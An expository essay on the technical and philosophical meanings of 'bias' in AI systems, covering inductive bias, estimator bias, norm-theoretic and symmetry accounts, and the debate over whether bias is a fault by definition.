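# When a tendency of an AI system counts as undesirable bias

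## Why every learning system has tendencies

When people call an artificial intelligence (AI) system biased, they usually mean that its outputs systematically lean in a way that treats someone unfairly or gets something wrong. Engineers and statisticians also use the word "bias" for things that involve no fault. Suppose a music service learns that one of its users plays mostly jazz, and recommends more jazz to her than to other people. Suppose also that a company screens applicants for an engineering job with a program that ranks men above women with equivalent qualifications. Both programs consistently favour some outputs over others, but nearly everyone would call the screening program biased, and few people would say the same of the music service. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the technical research, cites a real case similar to the screening program, in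 which a job recommendation system showed more science and engineering openings to men than to women.

The two programs share a *tendency*, a systematic and repeatable leaning towards some outputs over others. The term is neutral. An *undesirable bias* is a tendency that somebody ought to remove or reduce, and people disagree about what makes a tendency undesirable. Asking for systems with no tendencies would not settle the disagreement, because such systems could not learn. The technical senses of "bias", of which there are at least three, explain why.

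### The constant in a neuron

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, called the bias, which moves the threshold at which the neuron responds. With a single input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −6, the sum 2x − 6 is positive once x exceeds 3; with a bias of −10, x has to exceed 5. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace the name "bias" to ADALINE, a single-layer network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960.

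The constants called biases in a neural network have no direct connection with unfairness, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, includes a warning against confusing the two senses of the word. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) similarly advise lawyers that a complaint about a biased system concerns the effects of the weights. A network can do without many of its bias constants. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the internals of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, notes that modern model families frequently omit the constants from their largest layers, a design choice that experiments support. Lindloff and Siegert therefore overstate the case when they call them a fundamental component of these models. A "bias-free" layer can still contribute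 to any leaning that the weights encode.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning program to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit its data. Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a program with no such preference cannot generalise beyond the examples it has seen.

Suppose the music service describes every recording by three yes/no features: whether it has a saxophone, whether it is instrumental, and whether it runs over five minutes. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of recording. The listener has rated five of them.

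| Saxophone | Instrumental | Over five minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | liked |
| yes | yes | no | liked |
| yes | no | no | liked |
| no | yes | yes | disliked |
| no | no | no | disliked |
| yes | no | yes | ? |
| no | yes | no | ? |
| no | no | yes | ? |

She might like or dislike each of the three remaining kinds, so eight complete labellings fit her five ratings. She likes the long saxophone recording with vocals in four of them and dislikes it in the other four, and the other two unrated kinds split just as evenly. A program that treats all eight labellings as equally good therefore has no basis for predicting whether she will like any of the three. Studying the five ratings more closely would not help, because all eight labellings fit them perfectly.

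A person who looks at the table will probably conclude that she likes saxophones. But "she likes saxophones, except on long recordings with vocals" fits the ratings equally well. An inductive bias leads the person to choose the shorter rule. A programmer can build such a bias into a program in two ways. A *restriction* bias excludes some generalisations. If the program may only use rules that look at a single feature, for example, the saxophone rule is the only one that fits. A *preference* bias leaves every rule available but ranks them, for instance by trying the simpler ones first. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a preference bias a "soft inductive bias".

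Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general formula in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m observed examples, exactly k^(n−m) labellings fit the observations. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these give each label. In the music example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5, so 8 labellings fit the observations, and 4 of them give each answer for any unseen input.

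The same count shows that whatever a preference gains under some labellings, it loses under others. If the program adopts the saxophone rule, it gets all three unseen kinds right under one of the eight labellings, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under the last. The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing by coin flip. Results of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define a program's bias towards a target as its chance of hitting that target minus the chance that uniform random sampling would hit it. The saxophone program always picks the same one of the eight labellings, so its bias is 7/8 towards that labelling and −1/8 towards each of the other seven, which adds up to zero. They prove that the total is zero for any algorithm across all targets of a given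 size, and that an algorithm with zero bias towards a target does no better than random sampling at finding it.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a program can't avoid needing a built-in preference by learning one from experience, because learning which preferences work is another learning problem, to which the same count applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which an infinite population of creatures faces one test a day. Each creature answers by a fixed rule, and a wrong answer is fatal. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a leaning toward some rules only if the population starts with one.

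A more practical objection, which Montañez and colleagues attribute to McDermott, is that these theorems average over all conceivable problems, whereas engineers tailor their algorithms to the problems people actually have. That seems right, and it is a reason not to be pessimistic about machine learning because of the theorems. But it doesn't show that learning without bias is possible, because the tailoring is itself an inductive bias.

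*Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that every learning method must make restrictive assumptions, including deep neural networks. Modern neural networks are flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. So no tight restriction on what the networks can represent explains their success. In the leading explanations, the success comes from a preference in the training procedure. In simple linear models, for example, the standard procedure provably settles on the solution with the smallest weights, by one measure of size, among all those that fit the data exactly.

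### The bias of an estimator

Statisticians use the word differently again. An estimator is a procedure that computes a guess at an unknown quantity from a sample of data. Its bias is the average guess, over many samples, minus the true value. Its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their own average. The two combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

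The reason is short. The error of a single guess is its distance from the average guess plus the distance of the average guess from the truth. When one squares that sum and averages over many samples, the cross term vanishes, because distances from an average themselves average to zero. (If the quantity to be predicted is itself noisy, a further term appears that no procedure can reduce.)

Suppose the true value is 2, and an unbiased estimator has a variance of 4. Its mean squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. Halving every guess lowers the average guess to 1, so the bias is −1, and reduces the variance from 4 to 1. The mean squared error is then (−1)² + 1 = 2, half that of the unbiased estimator.

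Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, and it also applies to the choice of learning programs. A program limited to very simple rules tends to miss real patterns, which is a high-bias failure. A highly flexible one tends to fit accidental patterns in its data, so its answers vary widely from sample to sample. The classical advice was to choose a program somewhere in between. That advice has lost some of its authority because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that error on new data often rises as models approach the size at which they fit their training data perfectly, then falls again beyond it. The formula still holds for such models, but more flexibility need not eventually make predictions worse.

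In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the decomposition to the failures of advanced AI models. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a pull towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency among the options. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and found that the longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When they averaged several answers from one model, o4-mini, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. This evidence suggests that an employer could not remove a screener's leaning by running the screener ten times and averaging the scores. Hägele and colleagues add that bias in this sense exists only relative to a target, so it has no clear value for an open-ended question without a right answer.

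### From some bias to a particular bias

None of these arguments shows that any particular bias is good. The saxophone rule and a program that predicts the opposite on every unrated recording both have an inductive bias, and Mitchell's count, which treats all eight labellings alike, gives neither an advantage. Halving the guesses reduced the error only because the true value was small. If it had been 10, the bias would have been −5 and the error 26, compared with 4 for the unbiased estimator. With a variance of 4, halving helps only when the true value is within about 3.5 of zero, and a statistician who knows nothing about the true value cannot tell whether it is.

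Researchers disagree about whether theory can single out a good inductive bias. The usual candidate is simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity with its success on new data, and they note that the length of a model's description depends on the language used to write it. Ebtekar and colleagues agree about language, and propose measuring length relative to all the information a learner already has. They prove that a predictor which favours programs that are short by this measure does worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other has extra information about the data built in. No computer can run the predictor they describe, but they see some evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it.

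Even if they are right, the result concerns accurate prediction. A screener that learns from a company's past decisions might predict those decisions very well by favouring men. It needs some inductive bias to learn anything about applicants, but a screener that gave no weight to sex would have one too. So "every AI system is biased" is true in the technical sense, but it doesn't justify favouring men.

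### Users, values and protected groups

*Personalisation* means adapting a system's outputs to what it has recorded or inferred about a particular user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *alignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Both require the system to have tendencies. A music service without them would offer jazz listeners and opera lovers the same random list. Alignment needs them because values rank some outcomes above others. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) points out that a system without such preferences would be less likely to serve its users' values and projects.

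A *protected attribute* is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Computer scientists often use "sensitive attribute" to mean much the same thing. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Liu and colleagues note that a home address can correlate with race where ethnic groups live in different places, and that a person's style of language can reflect race and age. An employer who removes the question about sex from an application form may therefore leave much of the same information in the rest of the form.

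Emory and Grossman compare two dice weighted identically towards six. A gambler secretly uses one against opponents who expect a fair throw. Students openly make the other for a class challenge in which their teacher rewards sixes and allows any method. Both dice have the same tendency, so the tendency alone cannot explain what is wrong with the gambler's die.

There are four main positions on what makes an AI system's tendency an undesirable bias. The first defines bias neutrally, as systematic departure from a standard such as a true value, a moral norm or a law, and counts it as undesirable if the system ought to meet that standard. The second treats bias as a fault by definition, so a harmless tendency is not a bias. The third counts a tendency as an undesirable bias when nobody intended or wanted it. Finally, many computer scientists choose a fairness definition, a formal condition on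 outputs such as equal selection rates for men and women, and call a system biased when it doesn't meet that condition.

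## Bias as departure from a standard

Emory and Grossman describe two weighted dice. Both depart from the one-in-six standard for a fair die, but only the gambler had an obligation to use a fair one. People who use "bias" in its neutral sense draw the same distinction for AI systems. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, defend the neutral usage and define bias as deviation from a standard. An estimate that departs from the true population value is statistically biased, a judgement that departs from a moral norm is morally biased, and a decision that breaks a regulation is legally biased.

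The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London illustrate this with American employment figures, in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the whole population. Whether either figure also indicates a moral bias depends on why so few women, or so few men, enter the profession, and on what distribution of jobs would be just. Danks and London think the history of workplace discrimination against women gives more reason to suspect the engineering figure, though they allow that something wrongful could be keeping men out of speech pathology.

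Changing the standard can even reverse which results count as biased. When the United Kingdom cancelled its final school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had proposed, to bring them into line with earlier years' exam results. Teachers' grades usually run slightly high, so the unadjusted grades were biased by the standard of past results. But Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, explains that the model relied heavily on each school's record. If no student at a school had ever earned the top grade, nobody there could get it in 2020. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The adjusted grades were badly biased by the standard that a grade should reflect a student's own achievement.

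The neutral definition also explains a division in the research literature. A review, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), found two main conceptions of bias and no framework that unites them. Some researchers mean a persistent divergence from accuracy, and others mean a departure from equal or fair outcomes between social groups. On Danks and London's view, both sets of researchers agree that bias is a departure from a standard but choose different standards. The neutral sense is uncommon, however, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), which covers ten years of research.

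### Five sources of deviation

Danks and London sort biases by where they enter a system, partly because the remedy depends on the source. The most familiar source is the training data. Suppose a company wants to sell a self-driving car throughout the United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh. The car will probably learn local driving customs. It may show no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it will be statistically biased relative to American traffic as a whole.

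Developers may also skew the training data on purpose. Danks and London imagine a program that will help allocate healthcare and so shape the population it serves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group makes up 40% of the patients who need a specialist but, because of past injustice, receives only 20% of the referrals. A program that learns from accurate records will keep the group's share near 20%. If the developers reweight the records to make the share 40%, the data no longer match what happened, and the program becomes biased relative to the referral statistics. But if the developers are right about the 40%, the program also comes closer to the moral standard that care should follow need, and few people would want them to remove the statistical bias.

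A second source is *algorithmic focus*, meaning the choice of which information an algorithm uses. Suppose the law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's age, and age helps to predict repayment. A program that uses age has a legal bias. One that ignores age has a statistical bias, because it discards relevant information. No version of the program meets both standards, so "make it unbiased" is not an instruction that anyone could carry out. (Danks and London leave open the harder puzzle of whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for a legitimate trait that it cannot measure.)

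Bias can also come from the processing itself. The estimator that halves every guess, for example, is statistically biased but may still be the more accurate choice. Danks and London also describe an autonomous weapon with an "ethical governor", a module that prevents it from firing at apparent enemy combatants near a protected historical site. The module's purpose is to make the weapon deviate from what its targeting algorithm would otherwise do.

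*Transfer context bias* arises when people use a system in a setting its makers did not intend. A self-driving car built for American roads would do badly in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. A program designed around a research hospital's resources might allocate care badly in a rural clinic that lacks them. Whether such a failure counts as transfer context bias or training data bias depends on the makers' intentions. If they had meant to sell the car worldwide, its failure in Britain would count as training data bias.

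The last source of bias is *interpretation*. Danks and London describe a monitoring system that decides whom to watch using a "surveillance value" for each person. That number might express uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that the person is doing something suspicious, or a resemblance to known offenders. If the system treats a high uncertainty score as a high probability of wrongdoing, it will follow people who are merely hard to identify. Better training data would not help, because the score is accurate and the error is in how the system uses it.

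Stinson gives a real example of a harmless rule that became harmful in a new task. Alphabetical order is a fair way to divide people into queues at a conference desk, where every queue gets the same service. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes, but they could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson calculates from American census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. So alphabetical order also sorts people partly by ethnicity at a conference desk, but it puts nobody at a disadvantage there.

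Most people would agree on the relevant standard in these cases once someone pointed it out, but Danks and London also discuss a case where they would not. Some people think a self-driving car facing an unavoidable crash should minimise deaths and count every life equally, while others think it may give extra weight to its passengers. A car that protects its passengers is morally biased by the first group's standard but not by the second's, and whichever design the manufacturer chooses, somebody will call it biased. Suppose that people would trust self-driving cars only if the cars put passengers first, and that widespread use would greatly reduce road deaths. Then even someone who believes in counting lives equally might have a duty to accept the bias. So people who accept a standard and find that a system departs from it may still have reason not to correct the system.

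Danks and London conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative, because it leaves out the norm, the source and size of the deviation, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered. That seems too strong for ordinary speech. Someone who calls a hiring program biased against women has named a group and a direction, and listeners can guess the standard. The conclusion better fits disputes like the one over passengers, where the two sides can agree on everything the car does and still disagree about whether it is biased.

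### Norms and broken symmetries

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly develops the most detailed theory in this family, which he calls the norm-theoretic account. On this account, an objectionable bias involves a *systematic* departure from a *genuine* norm or standard of correctness. Danks and London don't require the departure to be systematic or the standard to be genuine.

A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) explains the first requirement with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The court is biased if its failures follow a pattern, for instance because the judge assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty. Occasional failures due to mistakes or faulty evidence do not by themselves make it biased. The second requirement excludes standards that nobody has reason to meet. The share of women in the general population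 is a good statistical baseline for aerospace engineering, but for Kelly, a departure from it is a bias in the pejorative sense only if some real norm requires the profession to match it.

Which norms are genuine can depend on a person's role. The same review gives the example of a mother at a swimming pool who can save only one of two drowning children, her own or a stranger's. She suppresses her partiality and saves the stranger's child, whose prospects she thinks are better. Most people would find her callous, but they would judge a lifeguard differently, because a lifeguard has a duty to protect every swimmer impartially. Kelly's account also explains why accusations of bias often produce counter-accusations, because when people disagree about which norm applies, each sees the other as departing from the right one.

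Kelly accepts that even a pejorative bias is sometimes the right choice. A basketball referee who fixes a game because terrorists have threatened to murder his family if he doesn't is biased, but morality requires him to fix it. As in Danks and London's point about trust in cars, another norm outweighs the one that the bias violates.

A biased coin doesn't fit this account very well. Antony (2022), in *The Constructive Role of Bias in Human Life*, uses such a coin as a model of bias in its basic sense, a tendency with nothing wrong about it. A coin that lands on heads 60% of the time violates no norm that applies to coins. Kelly answers that people call it biased because it breaks a *symmetry*, the expectation that each face is equally likely. He thinks that typical objectionable biases break symmetries too. For example, a biased admissions office gives different chances to two equally qualified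 applicants, who are alike in the respect that matters for admission.

Treating like cases differently is not always a fault. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, recounts Kelly's use of Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that stands exactly between two identical bales of hay. The donkey would starve if it treated the bales alike, so it would be better off with a bias in the neutral sense, such as always going left.

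Johnson prefers to define bias by its function, as whatever leads a mind or a machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which usually helps people see depth correctly. On this definition, inductive bias is the general case and prejudice is one variety of it. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that in many standard cases of bias, the evidence does not leave the answer open. One such case seems to be a judge who convicts a defendant out of racial hostility despite conclusive proof of innocence. In the same exchange, Berker questioned in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) whether "bias" has a neutral sense at all.

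### Three questions for a food charity

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger apply the symmetry idea to AI, defining bias, whether good or bad, as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A system can break symmetries in how its developers gather data, in how accurately it represents different groups, and in what it decides, and it can break one of these without breaking the others. They propose that a bias is unacceptable only if it makes the system inaccurate, leads to unfair treatment, or departs from a valid ideal for how the system should reason or proceed.

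One of their examples is a charity that ranks requests for emergency food. Its stated rule is to rank by severity of need, then by distance from its warehouse. Reviewers discover that requests from some places have been going straight to the bottom of the list. Suppose that the neglected requests all come from a single district, and that a program does the ranking by first scoring each household's need and then sorting the requests. Several faults could produce a leaning against that district, and the three questions have different answers for each fault.

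| What happens | Inaccurate? | Unfair? | Breach of the stated procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program scores need in the district too low, then sorts by score | Yes | Yes, equally hungry families wait longer | Not in the sorting step, which follows the scores |
| The program scores need correctly, then moves the district to the bottom | No | Yes | Yes |
| The charity changes its rule to put distance first, and the program follows it | No | Arguably | No |
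| The program scores need correctly and serves the most severe cases first | No | No | No |

The charity would have to correct the scores in the first case, repair the sorting in the second and reconsider its policy in the third. In the fourth it should do nothing, even if most of the district's requests rank low because its households are less hungry. The program still breaks a symmetry, since some households wait longer than others, but they wait longer because they are less hungry, which is a good reason.

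A single bias can also violate more than one standard. Waters and Honenberger mention a model of consumer preferences whose training data misrepresent how women behave. The model is inaccurate about women, and the resulting gap in accuracy between women and men is unfair. Collecting better data would address both problems.

A system may still be acceptable even if the answer to one of the questions is "yes." Waters and Honenberger, following the political philosopher John Rawls, allow that an unfair inequality may be acceptable if even the worst-off people benefit from the system and no fairer alternative is feasible. If the charity's only other option were to sort thousands of requests by hand, making every district wait longer, it might reasonably keep a flawed program while working on a better one.

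### Crimes, sums and referees

The usual objection to defining bias as deviation from a standard is that the definition includes things nobody calls biases. Waters and Honenberger point out that every crime would be a bias, because it departs from the standard of lawful behaviour. So would the performance of an athlete who fails to make a team, even if only 2% of those who try out succeed.

Kelly's word "systematic" keeps a single theft from counting as bias, but it doesn't exclude habitual shoplifting, which departs from a genuine norm every week. A symmetry standard handles this case better. By that standard, a shoplifter who takes whatever is easiest to carry is a thief but not biased. If he steals only from shops that immigrants own, people might well call him biased too, because he treats shops differently based on a difference that stands out as relevant.

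Errors of calculation are a harder test. Kelly considers people who systematically mispronounce certain words or repeat the same mistake in long division. A pupil who always leaves out a zero in the middle of an answer, for example, would divide 306 by 3 and get 12 instead of 102. The error is systematic and departs from a genuine standard of correctness, but a teacher would call the pupil mistaken rather than biased. A statistician might be more willing to call the method biased, since its wrong answers are always too small, but this technical sense of the word carries no reproach.

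Or suppose a basketball referee misunderstands a rule. An attacker who runs into a stationary defender commits a foul called charging. A defender who steps sideways into the attacker's path commits a foul called blocking. This referee calls charging in both cases, for both teams. He departs systematically from the rules, so he seems biased on Kelly's account, although most spectators would just think he was incompetent.

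At first, the symmetry definition gives the more natural answer. The referee treats the teams alike, so he is not biased between them. But he favours defenders over attackers, and a team that relies on driving to the basket will suffer more from his mistake. Whether he is biased depends on which symmetry is relevant. A hiring program that misreads every two-column CV raises the same difficulty. It seems merely defective until someone discovers that one group of applicants uses two columns more often.

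Kelly replies to the counterexamples that he is offering an *explication*, in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's sense. An explication replaces a loose everyday concept with a more exact one better suited to theory, and it may depart from ordinary usage at the edges. Zoologists did something similar when they stopped counting whales as fish. The reply is legitimate, but it covers only departures at the edges, and systematic mistakes in arithmetic and logic are very common. The label makes little practical difference, because a developer should repair a program that divides wrongly whatever the error is called. It would matter if a contract or a law required "unbiased" systems, because a broad definition would then turn ordinary defects into breaches.

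### How much the second step has to do

If almost anything can be a bias in the neutral sense, whether a bias is undesirable may depend entirely on the judgement of what is acceptable. Johnson concedes that a neutral account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. The three questions do not fully supply that theory. As Waters and Honenberger word them, the questions are whether a bias is inaccurate, unfair or contrary to process ideals "in any way that is unacceptable", so a person needs some view of what is acceptable before answering. Waters and Honenberger acknowledge this, and offer the questions as a guide to what evidence and arguments to look for, not as a test that sorts biases by itself. Kelly's account requires a similar judgement, since somebody has to decide which norms are genuine.

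The neutral description still helps make disagreements specific. Suppose two managers argue about whether the hiring program that ranks men above equally qualified women is biased. One has compared its rankings with the company's past decisions and found a close match. The other has compared them with the applicants' qualifications. Both are right about the facts. Once each has named a standard, they can argue about whether the past decisions were worth copying instead of whether the program is biased.

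The description may not be as neutral as its defenders hope. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on search engines and recommender systems, uses "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement. But it counts two sorts of discrepancy as bias. The first is between a system's data or outputs and the observable world. The second is between the observable world and the world that would exist if society had eliminated all illegitimate discrimination. Nobody can measure the second without deciding which discrimination is illegitimate.

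Accuracy is not always a value-free standard either, since, as *The Gold in Bias* (2026) notes, the labels that developers treat as correct can be subjective. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) objects more generally that calling something a "deviation from a standard" already assumes a standard. "The program deviates from this standard by this much" is therefore a factual claim only after somebody has chosen the standard, and that choice may itself be contested. This objection does not refute Danks and London, who insist that people name and defend their standards.

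*From Bias to Positionality* also reports a distinction that Franke draws from the philosopher Robert Nozick, between applying a standard unevenly and choosing a standard in a biased way. An employer who requires every applicant for a desk job to lift 40 kilograms, and tests them all identically, applies the standard evenly. Women will fail more often than men, but the results will not deviate from the employer's own rule. To show bias, a critic has to judge the rule itself by another standard, such as that a requirement should be relevant to the job. Danks and London's definition allows this, but the critic must still argue for that other standard.

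## Bias as a fault by definition

Danks and London treat whether a system is biased and whether its bias is objectionable as separate questions. Many people who write about AI think bias is objectionable by definition, just as murder is wrong by definition, while a killing may be accidental or lawful.

### Systematic and unfair

The best-known definition of this kind is from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed in 1996 that a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, credit them with the first explicit discussion of bias in computer systems. "Discriminates" must here mean treating some people worse than others, fairly or not, because otherwise "unfairly" would be redundant.

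The definition needs both "systematically" and "unfairly" to exclude ordinary credit checks and one-off glitches. Suppose a bank's program rejects everyone who missed ten loan payments last year. It treats these applicants worse than others every time, but for a good reason, and few people would call it biased. Now suppose a power cut corrupts a file, and the program rejects a woman who has never missed a payment. That is unfair to her, but it isn't systematic, because the next applicant with her record will get the loan. If the program instead takes points off everyone from one immigrant neighbourhood, whose residents repay as reliably as anyone else, it meets both conditions.

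The definition handles well some cases that are difficult for Kelly's norm-theoretic account. The pupil who leaves out zeros in long division makes a systematic error but treats nobody unfairly, so he is mistaken but not biased. The program that misreads two-column CVs is different, because it makes people lose interviews for a reason unrelated to the job. Since the definition covers individuals as well as groups, a critic could call that program biased without first showing that one ethnic group uses two columns more than others.

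Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by origin. As *From Bias to Positionality* summarises, preexisting biases come from society, technical ones from the system's construction, and emergent ones from its operation. The Toronto school boards' alphabetical queue would probably count as emergent, since the rule did no harm until the boards used it for classes that were short of teachers. The definition doesn't mention the designers' intentions.

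The definition's weak point is that it depends on the word "unfairly." Two people who disagree about whether a lender may consider age will also disagree about whether the lender's program is biased. They need a theory of wrongful discrimination to settle the question, and the definition doesn't provide one.

### The dispute over a neutral sense

Friedman and Nissenbaum chose a definition for a purpose, and other researchers are free to choose differently. Berker makes a more ambitious claim about what the word means. He doubts that "bias" has any non-pejorative sense. He is criticizing Kelly, who relies on such a sense at two important points in his book.

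A second, milder sense of "bias" can help Kelly defend his account against apparent counterexamples, such as the biased coin, which violates no norm. A philosopher can reply that the coin is biased only in the milder sense, and that a theory of objectionable bias doesn't have to cover it. That reply is unavailable if the word has only one sense.

The other is Kelly's answer to scepticism about the external world. A sceptic points out that a person would have exactly the same experiences if they were a brain in a vat fed by a computer, and asks how anyone can know that this isn't happening. Kelly concedes that people are biased against such hypotheses but maintains that they know the hypotheses to be false, which makes this a case of "biased knowing". This concession gives the sceptic little if "biased" is a neutral word, but a good deal if it always implies that something has gone wrong.

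Berker concludes that the distinction does not do what Kelly needs in either place. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly defends biased knowing against a dilemma Berker raises. He also resists the suggestion that everyone who uses "bias" without evaluating anything is misusing the word.

Usage gives each side some support. Antony thinks the basic sense of "bias" is neutral, but even she grants that the word usually connotes something bad. The word's history fits her view. According to Ghosh and Wilson, it comes from an Old French word for a slant and entered English through the game of bowls, where it described the lopsided weighting that makes a ball curve. But words can change meaning, as "nice" did when it stopped meaning "foolish", so this history is weak evidence about what "bias" means today.

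"This coin is biased, and there's nothing wrong with that" is an ordinary remark, but saying the same of a judge sounds like a joke. Kelly similarly thinks "biased" can express a negative evaluation of people and their beliefs but doesn't when applied to coins, dice or methods of predicting the weather. Berker's general claim therefore seems too strong, unless he can show that the word is a figure of speech when applied to coins, or a separate word with the same spelling.

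AI systems have something in common with both examples. A hiring program is a machine, like a weighted die, but it does part of a recruiter's job. When a newspaper reports that the program is biased against women, readers take the word as they would if it described a recruiter. So even if Kelly is right about coins, people who call a program biased will usually seem to be condemning it if it makes decisions about people, even if they don't mean to.

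### What harm, and to whom

If a claim of bias contains an accusation, whoever makes it should be able to say what the accusation is. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found that researchers often couldn't, or at least didn't. They read 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They call the analysis of bias "inherently normative", because it requires someone to judge some system behaviours good and others harmful. (They had set aside papers on inductive bias and other technical senses, so their claim concerns social bias and leaves a statistician's vocabulary alone.)

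The phrase "racial bias" shows the problem. Researchers had applied it, as if its meaning were obvious, to at least three findings:

- Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, with related words close together. In some embeddings, names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans were.
- Programs that score the emotional intensity of a sentence gave different scores depending on which group's names it contained.
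- Programs that detect offensive posts gave higher scores to tweets with features of African-American English.

The potential harm is fairly easy to identify in the third case. If a platform hides posts that score too high, Black users will lose posts that nobody should have found offensive. Harm is harder to identify in the first case, because the list of numbers harms nobody until someone builds a product with it, unless the association is itself demeaning. The second case is harder still, because a difference in scores might matter a great deal in one product and not at all in another. The findings also differ in whether the problem concerns the people a text mentions or the people who write it.

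Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state why a behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, and to be open about their moral reasoning. They separate *allocational* harms, where a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from *representational* harms, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many researchers imagined that a stereotype in an embedding would eventually distort CV filtering, but measured only the embedding. Stating the harm would have made it clear that they hadn't tested whether the stereotype affected the filtering.

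Identifying the harm can also change where people look for the cause. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019) on workers who label tweets as offensive or harmless. Telling the workers beforehand about possible differences in dialect made them significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. Someone who identifies the harm as wrongful censorship of Black authors therefore has a reason to examine the labelling instructions as well as the program.

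Many papers still leave bias undefined. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from four leading groups of conferences, and 155 of them, or 82%, gave no definition of "bias". Of those, 61 gave examples instead and 94 gave only a mathematical measure. The review doesn't make clear whether this has improved since 2020, because its abstract and introduction give conflicting figures for how many of the papers without a definition are recent. But Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that cited Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining the term.

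If bias is a fault, a measure alone can't define it. Ghosh and Wilson quote Ghate, Choudhry and Bannihatti Kumar (2024), who quantify gender bias in image retrieval as the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. If "normalised" means divided by the number of pictures, ten pictures of nurses, eight of them women, score 0.6, which may well be a fault. Ten pictures of pregnant patients will probably score 1, the maximum, but that needs no correction. The score doesn't show why an imbalance is harmful in one search and harmless in the other.

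### A bias claim as a moral demand

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), an article in *Bioethics*, makes the most detailed recent case for the pejorative sense. It calls an algorithm descriptively biased if its predictions are more accurate for some classes of people than for others, and normatively biased if that difference would also make it *pro tanto* wrong to use the algorithm on everyone. An action is pro tanto wrong if something is wrong with it, even if its benefits outweigh that wrong.

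The article gives two reasons not to use "bias" in both senses, even if writers say which they mean. First, because the word has strong negative connotations, an audience will hear the normative claim even when the speaker makes only the descriptive one. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) supports this worry, observing that computer scientists, legal scholars and ethicists often mean different things by the word. Second, if the descriptive usage did catch on, it might weaken a valuable social norm, because people who got used to hearing about harmless biases might take accusations of bias less seriously.

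Public policy gives another reason to define bias as a fault. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* notes that most guidelines on the ethical use of algorithms tell developers to avoid or reduce bias. That instruction is sensible if "bias" means a fault, but if it means any systematic tendency, developers would have to weaken the tendencies that make a system useful, which regulators do not want.

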